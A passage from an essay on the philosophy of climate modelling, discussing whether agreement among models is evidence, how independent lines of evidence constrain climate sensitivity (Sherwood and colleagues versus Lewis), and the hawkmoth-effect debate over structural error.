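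Lloyd's account also treats the models as a random sample from a varied population, although they share much of their code. But it needs less independence than Perrin's argument, which required methods free of shared errors. Lloyd's account requires the models to share a core and needs variety only in the rest.

### Ruling out rival explanations

The philosopher Jonah Schupbach proposed in 2018 that a new result adds support for a hypothesis when it rules out another explanation of the earlier results. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. Molecules striking the grains could have caused the motion, but so could some living force in the pollen. Later experimenters saw the same motion in inorganic particles, which ruled out the living force and was what they expected if molecules were the cause. More observations of pollen would not have ruled out the living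 force. On Schupbach's account, a new method is useful when it would very probably give the same result if the favoured hypothesis is true, and a different result if the rival is true.

Eric Winsberg applied this to climate models. Suppose a model gives a climate sensitivity above 2°C. The real sensitivity may be above 2°C, or the result may be an artefact of the model's large grid cells. Modellers can halve the size of the cells and run the model again. If the sensitivity is still above 2°C, the result is much less likely to be an artefact of cell size. They can then replace the cloud formula to test whether the result depends on it.

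O'Loughlin objected that existing ensembles don't work like this, because their models differ in many respects at once. When two such models agree, nobody can say which rival explanation their agreement rules out. This is a good objection to applying Winsberg's reasoning to CMIP, but a group that changes one part of its own model at a time can still use that reasoning.

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that Schupbach's account fails even for Winsberg's simple example of replacing the cloud formula. Molecules striking a grain make it move, but the Earth's climate sensitivity does not by itself make a computer produce any particular number. To explain why two models both give more than 2°C, one has to suppose that the real value is above 2°C and that both models are adequate for finding this out, and not by luck. Harris argues that if the difference between the two cloud formulas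 matters, at most one of the models can be adequate other than by luck, so the favoured explanation is false from the start. If the difference doesn't matter, the second model was bound to agree with the first, so running it tested nothing. Harris concludes that a scientist who is unsure whether the difference matters can't use the account either, because it fails in both cases.

This last step seems too quick. Suppose a scientist gives even odds on whether the difference matters. If it does not, the second model will certainly agree with the first, and if it does, the second model will agree half the time. Agreement then raises the probability that the difference is irrelevant from 1/2 to 2/3. This gives the scientist less reason to think that the first result was an artefact of the first model's cloud formula, which is roughly what Winsberg wanted. But the second run does not help rule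 out a fault that both models share, and Harris's argument is stronger on that point.

Harris suggests that agreement might sometimes count for a different reason. Suppose a detective knows that exactly one person in a room witnessed a murder, but not which one, and that the others can only guess or lie. If one person after another independently names the same suspect, the detective has good reason to believe them. After questioning eight people out of ten, for example, there is an 80% chance that the witness was one of them. This resembles Parker's condition that at least one model be adequate, and it has the same weakness when applied to climate models, because nobody knows how many plausible models there could be or whether the existing ones include an adequate one.

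### Asking agreement to choose a range

In *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, Dethier argues that philosophers have blamed climate models for a problem that lies mostly in the questions the models are used to answer. Agreement among models can be good evidence that climate sensitivity lies between 1.5 and 4.5°C rather than outside that range, but it cannot show that this range is a better answer than 1 to 5°C.

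For the comparison of inside with outside, Dethier uses a formula that builds on work by the philosopher Wayne Myrvold. Let *h*₁ be the hypothesis that the sensitivity is inside the range and *h*₂ the hypothesis that it is outside. Let *e* be the result of one model and *E* all the results together. Then:

Pr(*E*|*h*₁)/Pr(*E*|*h*₂) = [*S*(*E*, *h*₁)/*S*(*E*, *h*₂)] × ∏ Pr(*e*|*h*₁)/Pr(*e*|*h*₂)

The left side is the factor by which the results multiply the odds in favour of *h*₁. The product on the right (∏) is its value if the models were independent. *S* is the probability of getting all the results under a hypothesis divided by the product of their separate probabilities, so it measures how strongly the results go together under that hypothesis. If a shared error would make the models cluster inside the range even when the truth is outside it, *S*(*E*, *h*₂) is large and the fraction in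 square brackets weakens the evidence for *h*₁.

In Dethier's example, each of ten models gives a result that is only 1.5 times as probable if the sensitivity is inside the range as it is if the sensitivity is outside. Ten such results would multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, if they were independent. Dethier then supposes that *h*₂ explains the clustering five times as well as *h*₁ does, which reduces the factor to about 12. Someone who began with even odds should then be about 92% confident that the sensitivity is inside the range. So models that are individually weak and fairly dependent can still provide strong evidence together.

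Whether they do depends on the size of the reduction. In the last row of the table above, twelve answers would multiply the odds by about 26,000 if they were independent, but the common fault reduces that factor so much that unanimity counts against the agreed answer. Even if the chance of such a fault were only 1%, these voters would be right just 61% of the time when they all agreed. Dethier replies that there is no reason to expect faults like this in climate models, which scientists have examined thoroughly. Leaving out or simplifying a process usually makes a model less precise, but seldom makes it less accurate than a coin toss on yes-or-no questions. The models also tend to err in different ways. Dethier allows for exceptions. If scientists knew that all the models lacked a feedback worth 3°C, a result of 2°C would suggest a true value of about 5°C, which is outside the range.

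Dethier and Parker differ mainly over the burden of proof. Parker wants evidence that the models are reliable on a question before counting their agreement as evidence, while Dethier is willing to assume they are reliable until someone finds evidence that they aren't. Dethier's assumption seems reasonable for global temperature, because the physics gives an independent reason to trust the direction of the result. It is harder to accept for regional rainfall, because the physics often doesn't settle even whether rainfall will increase or decrease.

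The problem with overlapping ranges arises however good the models are. If every model gives a sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5°C, every model also gives one between 1 and 5°C, and between −100 and 100°C. The models agree on all three ranges, so their agreement cannot favour one of them. Perrin avoided this problem because he knew roughly how large each method's error could be, which left only one range compatible with all the results. Climate scientists have no comparable knowledge of their models' errors.

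Much climate research tries to estimate ranges. In 2013 the IPCC judged that climate sensitivity was likely to lie between 1.5 and 4.5°C, although the models gave values from 2.1 to 4.7°C. Dethier points out that the models did not even agree that the value lay within the panel's range, which the panel based on several kinds of evidence. Dethier expects more from statistical methods that use the whole spread of results, though these also need assumptions about how the ensemble relates to the real climate.

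However, Dethier's diagnosis does not cover the IPCC's maps, because they concern yes-or-no questions, such as whether rainfall will rise or fall at some place and whether the change will be significant. Parker's worry about reliability still applies to these questions.

### What patterns of agreement reveal

Parker has since proposed that agreement might help to show that models are reliable, even though agreement seems to be informative only if they are. Suppose researchers have many questions of one type, such as whether summer rainfall will rise or fall at each of several hundred places in the middle latitudes. If twelve independent models were each right 95% of the time, at least ten would agree on about 98% of the questions. If the models were no better than chance, at least ten would agree on about 4%. Researchers who find near-unanimity on almost every question can therefore rule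 out that the models are mediocre. If they mostly find narrow majorities, the models are probably mediocre at this type of question, and the majority's answer deserves little trust.

Models that are wrong 95% of the time would agree as often as models that are right 95% of the time. Suppose a researcher starts out 45% confident that the models are very good, 50% that they are no better than coin flips and 5% that they are very bad. One case of agreement among at least ten models changes these figures to about 87%, 4% and 10%. Further cases would eliminate the coin-flip possibility, but however many there were, the odds of very good against very bad would stay at nine to one. Only other evidence, such as an understanding of the processes involved, can change those odds.

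Parker's method also assumes that most of the models are about equally reliable and that the ensemble is equivalent to at least half a dozen independent models. Researchers must decide which questions belong to the same type, and models that do well on rainfall in one region may do badly in another. Neighbouring places share much of their weather, so several hundred grid points provide far fewer than several hundred separate tests. The method is sensible, but its biggest limitation at present is that strong agreement tends to occur on questions scientists could already answer with confidence, so it has taught them little so far.

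### Agreement across generations

A new generation of models usually includes processes that the previous one left out, represents others more accurately and corrects some programming errors. If its projections are still much the same, those faults probably had little effect on the earlier results. Parker thinks this fits Schupbach's account well, because the new models help to rule out the specific rival explanation that the earlier projections resulted from the older models' cruder design.

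In 2013 Reto Knutti and Jan Sedláček compared patterns of temperature and rainfall change in the third and fifth rounds of CMIP and found them similar. They concluded that climate change in this century will probably exceed that of the last, even if the world cuts its greenhouse gas emissions by about 90% by 2100. As evidence, they cited simpler models, theoretical understanding and observed changes as well as the two generations of CMIP models.

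Modellers build most new models from old ones, so agreement between generations tests only the parts they changed. If models in the fifth round kept a mistake from the third, comparing the two rounds would not reveal it. A later improvement may reveal such a mistake, as when more realistic clouds over the Southern Ocean raised the climate sensitivity of some models in the sixth round.

That round also showed how much weight climate scientists give to agreement between generations of models. They suspected the hot models before the older ones because theory and observations also supported the earlier projections. Without that support, suspecting the older models would have been just as reasonable.

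### Which claims agreement supports

Agreement among models is most useful for broad yes-or-no claims where scientists also understand the cause. For example, models from different groups all project that the Arctic will warm more than the globe as a whole, so this result is very unlikely to come from one group's code or choice of cloud formula. The same agreement does little to establish whether the Arctic will warm twice or four times as much as the globe.

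When climate models agree on whether a region will become wetter or drier, their agreement is some evidence for the projection if the projected change is large compared with the models' known biases. It is considerably stronger evidence if someone can also explain the change, for instance by a shift in a storm track that the models simulate well today. If the change is small or nobody can explain it, agreement among 80% of the models may reflect only a bias that most of them share.

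Agreement among models gives the least protection against errors that appear only in a new regime. Groups can estimate how independent their models are by comparing the models' errors under present conditions, but this comparison cannot reveal that a model omits a process that becomes important only in a much warmer world. Models that differ in every respect anyone has checked could all omit that process and might then agree closely on a wrong projection.

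## Independent lines of evidence

Climate models that agree may still share a mistake, and the best protection is evidence unlikely to contain it. In 1840 the philosopher William Whewell used the word "consilience" to describe when different kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. His main example was Newton's theory of gravity, which explained both the orbits of the planets and the precession of the equinoxes, a slow wobble of the Earth's axis that had seemed unrelated to them. He thought a false theory was unlikely to fit such different facts by accident.

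Consilience requires lines of evidence that are open to different errors, but climate models often share the same ones. A shell that grew in the sea three million years ago contains chemical traces of the water's temperature, which don't depend on what modellers know. Scientists may misread those traces, but probably for different reasons than the ones that make models wrong.

The historian of science Naomi Oreskes and her colleagues argued in 1994 that nobody can verify a model of a natural system. Such systems are always open to influences that the model leaves out, and a good match with observations may come from errors that cancel. In a 2007 essay, Oreskes wrote that the case for human-caused warming meets several standards, including consilience, the agreement of independent lines of evidence. Winsberg wants varied evidence because, on the account of robustness discussed above, ruling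 out a fault common to all models requires evidence of another kind.

### What three agreeing lines are worth

Suppose a scientist gives even odds that climate sensitivity is above 2°C and then examines three lines of evidence. Each has a 75% chance of favouring this hypothesis if it is true and a 25% chance if it is false, so a favourable result multiplies the odds by three. If the errors are independent and all three results are favourable, the odds become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, a probability of 96%.

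Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the scientist has interpreted all three lines with a mistaken assumption, which makes them favour the hypothesis whether or not it is true. For each line still to count three to one on its own, its chance of a favourable result without the mistake must be 72.2% if the hypothesis is true and 16.7% if it is false. The probability that all three are favourable is then:

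- if the hypothesis is true: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.722³ = 0.439
- if it is false: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.167³ = 0.104

The odds are only 4.2 to 1, a probability of 81%. With just two lines open to the same mistake, the odds would have been 4.6 to 1. The third line slightly weakens the case because the mistake would make all three agree. If the third line had been free of the mistake, it would have raised the odds to almost 14 to 1, or 93%.

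### Three ways to estimate climate sensitivity

A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that climate sensitivity was between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and the IPCC still gave that range in 2013. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) narrowed it by combining evidence from climate processes, warming since the nineteenth century and ancient climates.

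Sherwood and colleagues estimated effective sensitivity, or *S*, which is easier to calculate than the warming at full equilibrium. To calculate it in a model, researchers suddenly quadruple the carbon dioxide and plot the planet's energy imbalance against its warming for 150 years. They fit a straight line to the points, extend it to zero imbalance, and halve the warming there to get *S* for one doubling. Sherwood and colleagues put the equilibrium warming about 6% higher than *S* on average. Most of the uncertainty in *S* comes from the net feedback (Marvel and Webb, 2025), and each line of evidence is a different way to estimate it.

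The process line adds up separate estimates of the feedbacks, as in the physical argument above. The main weakness is the estimate for clouds. The total is −1.30 ± 0.44 W/m² per °C. Dividing the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, 4.0 W/m², by the size of this total gives a sensitivity of about 3.1°C.

The historical line compares the observed warming with the forcing that caused it:

*S* ≈ *F*₂ₓ × Δ*T*/(Δ*F* − Δ*N*)

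Here *F*₂ₓ is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, Δ*T* is the warming, Δ*F* is the net forcing and Δ*N* is the change in the Earth's energy imbalance. Suppose the warming is 1°C, the imbalance is 0.6 W/m² and the forcing is 3.0 W/m² before subtracting the cooling by aerosols. The sensitivity is then 2.1°C if aerosols offset 0.5 W/m², 2.9°C if they offset 1.0 W/m² and 10°C if they offset 2.0 W/m². Uncertainty about aerosols therefore makes a high sensitivity much harder to rule out from this record than a very low one.

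The other weakness is the changing geographical pattern of warming described above, which has recently favoured reflective low clouds over the eastern Pacific. Because this pattern is expected to reverse, Sherwood and colleagues weakened the historical feedback by about 0.5 W/m² per °C. In the middle case above, that would reduce the feedback from 1.4 to 0.9 and raise the sensitivity from 2.9 to 4.4°C, so the estimate depends about as much on the correction as on the observations.

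The evidence from ancient climates comes mainly from two periods. One is the height of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, when the Earth was some 5 ± 1°C colder than before industrialisation. Air bubbles in ice cores show that the atmosphere then held only about 190 ppm of carbon dioxide. Sherwood and colleagues estimated the forcing, in W/m², as −2.3 from carbon dioxide, −0.9 from methane and nitrous oxide, −3.2 from the ice sheets, −1.1 from vegetation and −1.0 from dust. The total is about −8.4 ± 2, and a simple calculation gives a sensitivity of 5 × 4.0/8.4 = 2.4°C. After allowing for feedbacks that differ in a colder climate, they found a most likely value of about 2.5°C.

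The second period is a warm part of the Pliocene, 3.0 to 3.3 million years ago, when the Earth was perhaps 3 ± 1°C warmer than before industrialisation and the air held about 375 ppm of carbon dioxide. Smaller ice sheets and different vegetation account for some of that warmth. Sherwood and colleagues assumed that these slow changes had increased the response to greenhouse gases by about half, and found a most likely sensitivity of 3.2°C. Evidence from both periods is limited because scientists have to infer the temperatures and much of the forcing from indirect traces. If the Pliocene air held only 350 ppm and the slow changes added little, the same 3°C of warming would imply a sensitivity of about 6.5°C.

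### How multiplying likelihoods narrows the range

A likelihood is the probability of the observed evidence if a given sensitivity were true. Sherwood and colleagues calculated it for each line of evidence over a range of possible sensitivities and multiplied the results, so a value that fits one line badly gets a low probability. They point out that evidence for a sensitivity above 3°C would be consistent with other evidence for one between 0 and 4°C, and that together they would put it between 3 and 4°C.

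The same happens with less sharply defined ranges. The historical estimate of the feedback can be approximated as −1.07 ± 0.55, and the process estimate is −1.30 ± 0.44. Multiplying the two distributions gives −1.21 ± 0.34, which is narrower than either.

Sherwood and colleagues also described what would have to be true for climate sensitivity to be extremely low or high. A sensitivity of 1°C would require an ice age only 3°C colder than the pre-industrial climate and an ice-sheet forcing of about −8 W/m², whereas estimates are typically between −2 and −4. A sensitivity of 6°C would require an ice age about 7°C colder, with everything except carbon dioxide having less than half its estimated effect. Both scenarios are unlikely, but the second is somewhat more plausible.

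The table gives their main result and some of the tests they ran on it.

| Calculation | Median (°C) | 66% range (°C) | 5–95% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three lines | 3.1 | 2.6 to 3.9 | 2.3 to 4.7 |
| Without process understanding | 3.1 | 2.4 to 4.1 | 2.0 to 5.2 |
| Without warming since the nineteenth century | 2.9 | 2.3 to 3.7 | 2.0 to 4.6 |
| Without ancient climates | 3.3 | 2.6 to 4.6 | 2.2 to 6.4 |
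| All three lines, different prior | 3.5 | 2.8 to 4.5 | 2.4 to 5.7 |

The last row concerns the prior, the probabilities assigned before considering the evidence. In the main calculation, equal intervals of feedback are equally probable under the prior. A feedback between 1 and 2 W/m² per °C corresponds to a sensitivity of 2 to 4°C, and one between 0.5 and 1 to a sensitivity of 4 to 8°C, so this prior makes a sensitivity of 2 to 4°C twice as probable as one of 4 to 8°C. If equal intervals of sensitivity were equally probable instead, the range from 4 to 8°C would be twice as probable as the range from 2 to 4°C. The choice of prior would matter little if the evidence were stronger.

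Sherwood and colleagues concluded that the 66% range for climate sensitivity stays within 2.3 to 4.5°C under plausible tests, and the 5–95% range within 2.0 to 5.7°C. They advised more caution about the 5–95% range. The plausible tests included dropping the evidence from either ancient period, but not from both. Rejecting all the evidence from ancient climates would mean accepting an upper limit of 6.4°C.

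### Lewis's lower estimate

Nicholas Lewis, an independent researcher, reanalysed the same kinds of evidence in 2022 with nearly the same equations. His median estimate of climate sensitivity was 2.16°C, with a 66% range of 1.75 to 2.7°C and a 5–95% range of 1.55 to 3.2°C. He put the chance that sensitivity was below 2.3°C at more than 50%, compared with 5% in Sherwood and colleagues' analysis. The table follows the breakdown in Lewis's *Comment on “Opinion”* (2025).

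| Change, added to those above it | Median afterwards (°C) |
|---|---|
| Sherwood and colleagues' main result | 3.1 |
| Corrected likelihoods and a different prior | 3.23 |
| Different forcing for doubled carbon dioxide and a different ratio of equilibrium warming to *S* | 2.82 |
| IPCC figures for past warming and for forcings other than aerosols | 2.64 |
| Revised estimates for the ice age and the Pliocene | 2.36 |
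| Weaker cloud feedback and a slightly stronger Planck response | 2.19 |
| Weaker aerosol cooling and a smaller correction for the warming pattern | 2.16 |

Lewis criticised the statistics, but correcting them raised the estimate. The largest reduction in the estimate comes from the straight line that defines *S*. In most models the feedback weakens during the 150 years, so the points follow a curve, and a straight line through them underestimates the forcing at the start. Lewis argues that anyone who uses the slope of this line as the feedback must also use the lower forcing that the line gives. By this reasoning, the process and historical estimates were about 16% too high.

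The arithmetic looks right if the feedback estimates correspond to that slope. This correspondence is clearer for feedbacks taken from simulations than for those inferred from observations. But the correction also makes *S* a less direct guide to the eventual warming. Lewis put the equilibrium warming about 13.5% above *S*, so Lewis's median corresponds to roughly 2.45°C at equilibrium, still well below the 3.3°C for Sherwood and colleagues.

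A post on the climate scientist Judith Curry's blog, *Important new paper challenges IPCC’s claims about climate sensitivity* (2022), welcomed Lewis's result and pointed out that most of the models in the IPCC's 2021 report had sensitivities above his likely range. A response republished in Skeptical Science's *Climate Sensitivity* described the 2020 assessment as reasonable and Lewis's disagreement as unsurprising.

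Sherwood and Forest (2024), in *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?*, described the alleged errors as differences of opinion. They attributed Lewis's lower result to "a selective use of evidence", above all the choices about aerosols and the pattern of warming. They said these choices had let Lewis rule out a high sensitivity from the historical record. Lewis's position is stronger on this point, because Lewis's 5–95% range from the historical record alone was 1.2 to 7.6°C, which includes high sensitivities, and undoing both choices would have changed the combined median by less than 0.05°C.

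Sherwood and Forest's more general objection is harder to answer. They argue that when several approaches are plausible, researchers should average over them, because choosing one makes the range too narrow. Nearly all of Lewis's changes to the inputs lowered the estimate, and some are open to dispute. For example, the ice age cooling Lewis used matches a 2022 reconstruction, but two other recent studies found stronger cooling. Lewis replies that the reanalysis kept or widened almost all the input uncertainties. That helps, but widening the range around a disputed central value is not the same as averaging over the alternatives. The radiation trends that Myhre's group studied in 2025 also count against a sensitivity near 2.2°C, if models link those trends to sensitivity correctly.

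Even in Lewis's analysis, a sensitivity below 1.5°C is very unlikely. The lines of evidence therefore provide good support for the claim that doubling carbon dioxide causes substantial warming, but they are less useful for determining whether that warming is 2.2 or 3.1°C.

### How independent the lines are

Sherwood and colleagues assumed that the lines are independent and multiplied their likelihoods. They looked for errors that might affect more than one line and found that some would partly cancel. For example, if the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide is 4.4 W/m² instead of 4.0, the simple ice-age estimate rises from 2.4 to 2.5°C. In the historical example with aerosols at 1.0, the estimate falls from 2.9 to 2.7°C if carbon dioxide supplied 2.2 of the 3.0 W/m². Because the two estimates move in opposite directions, combining them reduces the effect of the error.

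The pattern of warming in the Pacific is a more worrying source of shared error. The historical correction and the estimate of the low-cloud feedback both assume that the eastern Pacific will eventually catch up with the west, as models predict. If the stronger warming in the west is partly a lasting response to carbon dioxide, both lines overestimate the sensitivity. Sherwood and colleagues tested a shared error of this kind and found that it widened the 90% range from these two lines only slightly, from 2.2–6.9°C to 2.1–7.4°C, because the separate errors in each line are much larger.

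This test is less reassuring than it looks because it allowed the shared error to go in either direction, although Sherwood and colleagues describe the risk as one-sided. A symmetrical error widens the range, but a one-sided error would also lower its centre.

Researchers also use models to interpret ancient climates. Sherwood and colleagues used one set of simulations to estimate the effect of slow changes in the Pliocene, which ranged from nothing to a doubling of the response. Lewis used a newer set for the same purpose and to infer global warming from tropical sea temperatures. The newer simulations and a wider margin of error for the Pliocene temperature lowered the combined median by 0.15°C, mostly because the models had changed rather than the geological record.

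Sherwood and colleagues reply that each line depends on different aspects of the models. The process line uses the response of clouds to global warming, the historical correction uses regional differences in ocean warming, and the ancient line uses the atmosphere's response to things like ice sheets. They found no sign that models with a stronger cloud feedback also need a larger historical correction. However, modellers know the historical temperature record and may have discarded models that did not fit it. To limit the effect of any such selection, they also drew their cloud estimates from weather observations and detailed simulations, and their aerosol estimates from studies that did not use the temperature record.

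Independent lines of evidence also give some protection against processes that nobody has thought of. A strong unknown cloud feedback would probably have affected both the warming since the nineteenth century and the ancient climates. The lines of evidence would then conflict, unless a second, unrelated unknown effect hid the first. The protection is weaker for a process that starts only in a much warmer world, because only ancient warm periods might reveal it.

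### Ancient climates as a test of another regime

Ancient climates are the closest thing to a test of climate models outside present conditions. They involved every process in the real climate system, and their temperature changes were several times larger than the warming since the nineteenth century. They can reveal faults in models that match today's climate well, as the last ice age did for CESM2. Sherwood and Forest report that an improved version, with a climate sensitivity of 4°C, predicted that period well.

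The ice age is a poor analogue in other ways. It was colder, and ice sheets caused more of the forcing than carbon dioxide did. Ice sheets will have no comparable role in the coming century. To apply the result to a warmer world, scientists must know how feedbacks change with temperature and with the pattern of cooling. Sherwood and colleagues assumed that the climate was less sensitive in the ice age and raised their estimate for today to compensate. Lewis kept this adjustment in 2022, but now cites *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* (Cooper, Armour and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that the estimate should be lowered instead.

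The Pliocene was warm, but today's carbon dioxide concentration of 427 ppm already exceeds the central estimate for that period. Pliocene climate changes also took thousands of years, long enough for ice sheets and forests to adjust. Climate models with quite different sensitivities all simulate the period plausibly, so it provides little evidence about which model is right.

During a much earlier warming, about 56 million years ago, carbon dioxide rose from perhaps 900 to 2,400 ppm, far beyond 556 ppm, and the Earth warmed by about 5°C. The most likely sensitivity estimated from this event is around 2°C. Sherwood and colleagues left it out of their main result because the continents were in different positions and the climate was already much hotter than today's, and they had little basis for estimating how these differences changed the feedbacks.

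## Errors in the equations and the form a projection may take

If a climate model's equations have the right form, modellers face only parameter uncertainty. A number in a cloud formula may be wrong, but a correct value exists even if nobody knows it, and modellers can in principle find a better one. If the formula itself has the wrong form, the model has a structural error that no number can fix, and the best setting for temperature may be a poor one for rainfall.

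Modelling groups explore parameter uncertainty by running one model many times with different plausible settings. All the runs in such a perturbed-parameter ensemble use the same equations, so they have the same structural errors. An ensemble of different models, such as CMIP's, varies the equations too, but only among forms that some group has thought of and has enough computing power to run.

Enlarging an ensemble does not expose an error that all its members share. Suppose each model misses the truth by a shared error *b* plus an individual error, and the individual errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of *s*. The expected squared error of the average of *N* models is then:

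*b*² + *s*²/*N*

If *b* is 1°C and *s* is 0.5°C, the individual errors typically shift the average by 0.16°C with ten models and by 0.05°C with a hundred. In both cases the average is about 1°C off. The spread among the models stays near 0.5°C because the shared error moves them all by the same amount. Someone who treated the models as a random sample centred on the truth would become more confident in the wrong answer as the number of models grew.

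### A pond with a slightly wrong equation

Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argued that even a tiny structural error can ruin the probabilities from a nonlinear model, one whose output does not change in proportion to its input. Their example is a pond of fast-breeding fish. Let *r* be the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold, and let *u* = *r*(1 − *r*). A forecaster's model and the true law give next week's share as follows (the true law is simplified here from a longer but equivalent formula):

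Model: 4*u*

True law: 3.92*u* + 0.32*u*²

The two never differ by more than 0.005, or half a percent of the pond's capacity, in a single week. Yet the error is structural, because no single multiplier is right throughout. The multiplier 4 is exactly right when the pond is half full, but the right value falls towards 3.92 as the pond nears empty or full.

According to the model, a pond that starts 10% full will be 92% full after two weeks, 82% after four and 40% after eight. Under the true law, it will be 91%, 85% and 0.4% full. The pond is chaotic, and small differences roughly double each week on average, so a discrepancy of 0.5% of the pond's capacity can grow to more than half its capacity in about seven weeks. Making the equation ten times more accurate would delay the failure by little more than three weeks.

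Forecasters usually cope with chaos by giving probabilities, so Frigg and colleagues tested whether that works here. They took 1,024 slightly different starting populations, ran them forward under both the true law and the model, and counted how many ended up in each of 32 equal intervals. The two distributions overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but hardly at all after eight. The true law still gave useful probabilities then, while the model assigned almost no probability to what actually happened. When they repeated the test from 2,048 random starting points, the model's eight-week probabilities were about right in only a quarter of cases. In almost half, they were about as wrong as in the original example.

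The four-week probabilities look close to the true ones, but a casino that used them to set its odds would go bust. Frigg and colleagues simulated this with nine gamblers, who each started with £1,000 and knew nothing that the casino didn't. Each always bet a tenth of their money on outcomes to which the casino gave a probability within a certain band, such as 1/16 to 1/8. After 2,500 rounds, seven had at least ten times their original money. In 2,048 further simulations, the casino started with £1 million, usually went bust within a few rounds and never lasted much beyond 40.

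The hawkmoth effect is the loss of predictive skill through small structural errors in a model. Erica Thompson introduced the name in 2013 by analogy with the butterfly effect, the sensitivity of chaotic systems to their starting conditions. Frigg and colleagues consider the hawkmoth effect more serious, because giving probabilities instead of a single forecast deals with the butterfly effect but not with a wrong equation.

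### From the pond to rainfall in London

Frigg and colleagues acknowledge that a pond with one variable proves little about the climate. To generalise, they appeal to mathematical work on structural stability. A system is structurally stable if small changes to its equations change its trajectories only slightly. Most continuous systems with two variables are stable, but Stephen Smale showed in 1966 that this does not hold for systems in general. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction should have to show that it is stable. They say they know of no rigorous proof that instability makes probability forecasts go wrong as they did in the pond.

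Their main practical target was UKCP09, a set of climate projections that the British government published in 2009 to help planners adapt. It divided the country into squares 25 kilometres across, so London and Oxford could have different projections, and gave each square probabilities up to 2100 for measures such as the temperature of the hottest summer day and the rainfall of the wettest winter day. The underlying global model, HadCM3, had cells nearly 300 kilometres across in the middle latitudes, each big enough to hold more than a hundred of the squares.

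Frigg, Smith and Stainforth (2015), in *An assessment of the foundational assumptions in high-resolution climate projections*, describe how the project bridged that gap. It ran a version of the model that needed less computation, whose ocean was 50 metres deep and had no currents, many times with different parameter settings. It then used statistical methods to estimate the results for untried settings, bring in observations and add local detail. To allow for structural error, the project used a correction derived from other climate models. Frigg and colleagues object that the other models share many errors with HadCM3, so differences between the models cannot measure how far they all are from the real climate. They compare this to correcting a Newtonian forecast of Mercury's orbit using other Newtonian forecasts.

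Readers can easily misunderstand such detail. For example, one of the projections had a central estimate that, with medium emissions, summer rainfall in central London would fall by 20 to 30%. Frigg and colleagues take this to mean that the median of the distribution lies in that range. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead reports a probability of 0.5 that the reduction itself will be between 20 and 30%, which would require a much narrower distribution.

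### Whether the example generalises

Winsberg and Goodwin (2016) argue in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments* that the case against such models is an argument by analogy and that most of its claims are overstated. One important difference is that climate projections, unlike weather forecasts, concern long-run averages and do not depend on the starting state.

The pond example partly supports them. When Frigg and colleagues kept the simulation running, the two distributions looked similar again after 16 and 32 weeks, because both had settled close to the pond's long-run pattern. The wrong equation would therefore have given roughly the right answer for how often the pond would be more than half full over many years. Frigg and colleagues reply that similar equations need not have similar long-run patterns, and that the climate has no fixed long-run pattern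 while its forcing is changing.

*An antidote for hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2017) challenges the mathematics. In a strongly chaotic system, almost any small error in the starting conditions leads to a large error later. A lack of structural stability is a weaker property, since it means only that some small change to the equations would make a large difference. It gives no reason to think that most small changes would, or that the errors in a particular climate model do. There is also no natural way to measure how close two equations are, so it is hard to say in general what counts as a small error.

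Nabergall and colleagues also object that the hawkmoth argument, if it worked, would count against projections of global temperature as much as against those for a 25-kilometre square. Frigg and colleagues had said that their argument casts no doubt on human-caused warming, which basic physics and observations support. Nabergall and colleagues answer that scientists also need models to attribute the observed warming to its causes. They are right about attribution, but the hand calculation of 2.0°C for doubled carbon dioxide hardly uses the kind of model at issue, so much of the case for warming would hold even if the hawkmoth argument were sound.

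The revised version of *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* accepts that in some cases structural errors seem to destroy forecasting skill faster than ordinary chaos does, and asks how common this is. In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) maintain that the criticisms fail. They claim that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits its ability to give useful probabilities. This conditional claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't establish that climate models are unstable in a way that matters for the questions people use them to answer.

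### Conclusions that depend on a doubtful assumption

Dethier (2021) argues in *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos* that both sides have paid too much attention to chaos. The solar system is chaotic, but small differences take about five million years to grow substantially, so astronomers can predict the planets' positions precisely. Even the Newtonian forecast for Mercury is off by only about a fortieth of the moon's apparent width after a century.

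A small structural error can also lead to a large mistake in a system that isn't chaotic. When a planet's elliptical orbit was nearly circular, seventeenth-century astronomers could hardly tell whether the sun was at a focus of the ellipse or at its centre, but the two cases imply different laws of gravity. If the sun is at a focus, the planet's acceleration towards it is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them, whereas if the sun is at the centre, the acceleration is directly proportional to the distance. Dethier calls a conclusion unsafe if it would lose its support under another assumption that the evidence also makes fairly likely.

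This is a better test for climate projections than the pond. In the physical argument set out earlier, lowering the cloud feedback from +0.42 to −0.10 reduces the warming from doubled carbon dioxide from 3.4 to 2.3°C. So the claim that the planet will warm substantially is safe, but the claim that it will warm by more than 3°C is much less so. An error in the cloud feedback shifts the long-run average itself and has little to do with chaos. Asking only about long-run statistics, as Winsberg and Goodwin recommend, therefore protects a projection from errors like the one in the pond but not from this kind.

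A projection of summer rainfall in London is far less reliable, because a plausible change in how a model simulates storms or clouds could turn a large projected reduction into a small one. Dethier reads the work of Frigg's group as explaining why local projections are imprecise and will probably remain so. In *Predicting under Structural Uncertainty*, Bschir and Braunack-Mayer reach a similar position from a statistical perspective. They think Frigg and colleagues underrate the tools for handling uncertainty about a model's structure, but they concede that the argument reveals serious limits for climate models.

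So useful probabilities may still be possible despite the hawkmoth argument, but the replies to it do not show that UKCP09's probabilities were trustworthy. Planners would need separate evidence that UKCP09's correction for structural error was large enough. Britain has since issued new projections, UKCP18, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as an open question whether the same objections apply to them.

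### Four ways to report one range

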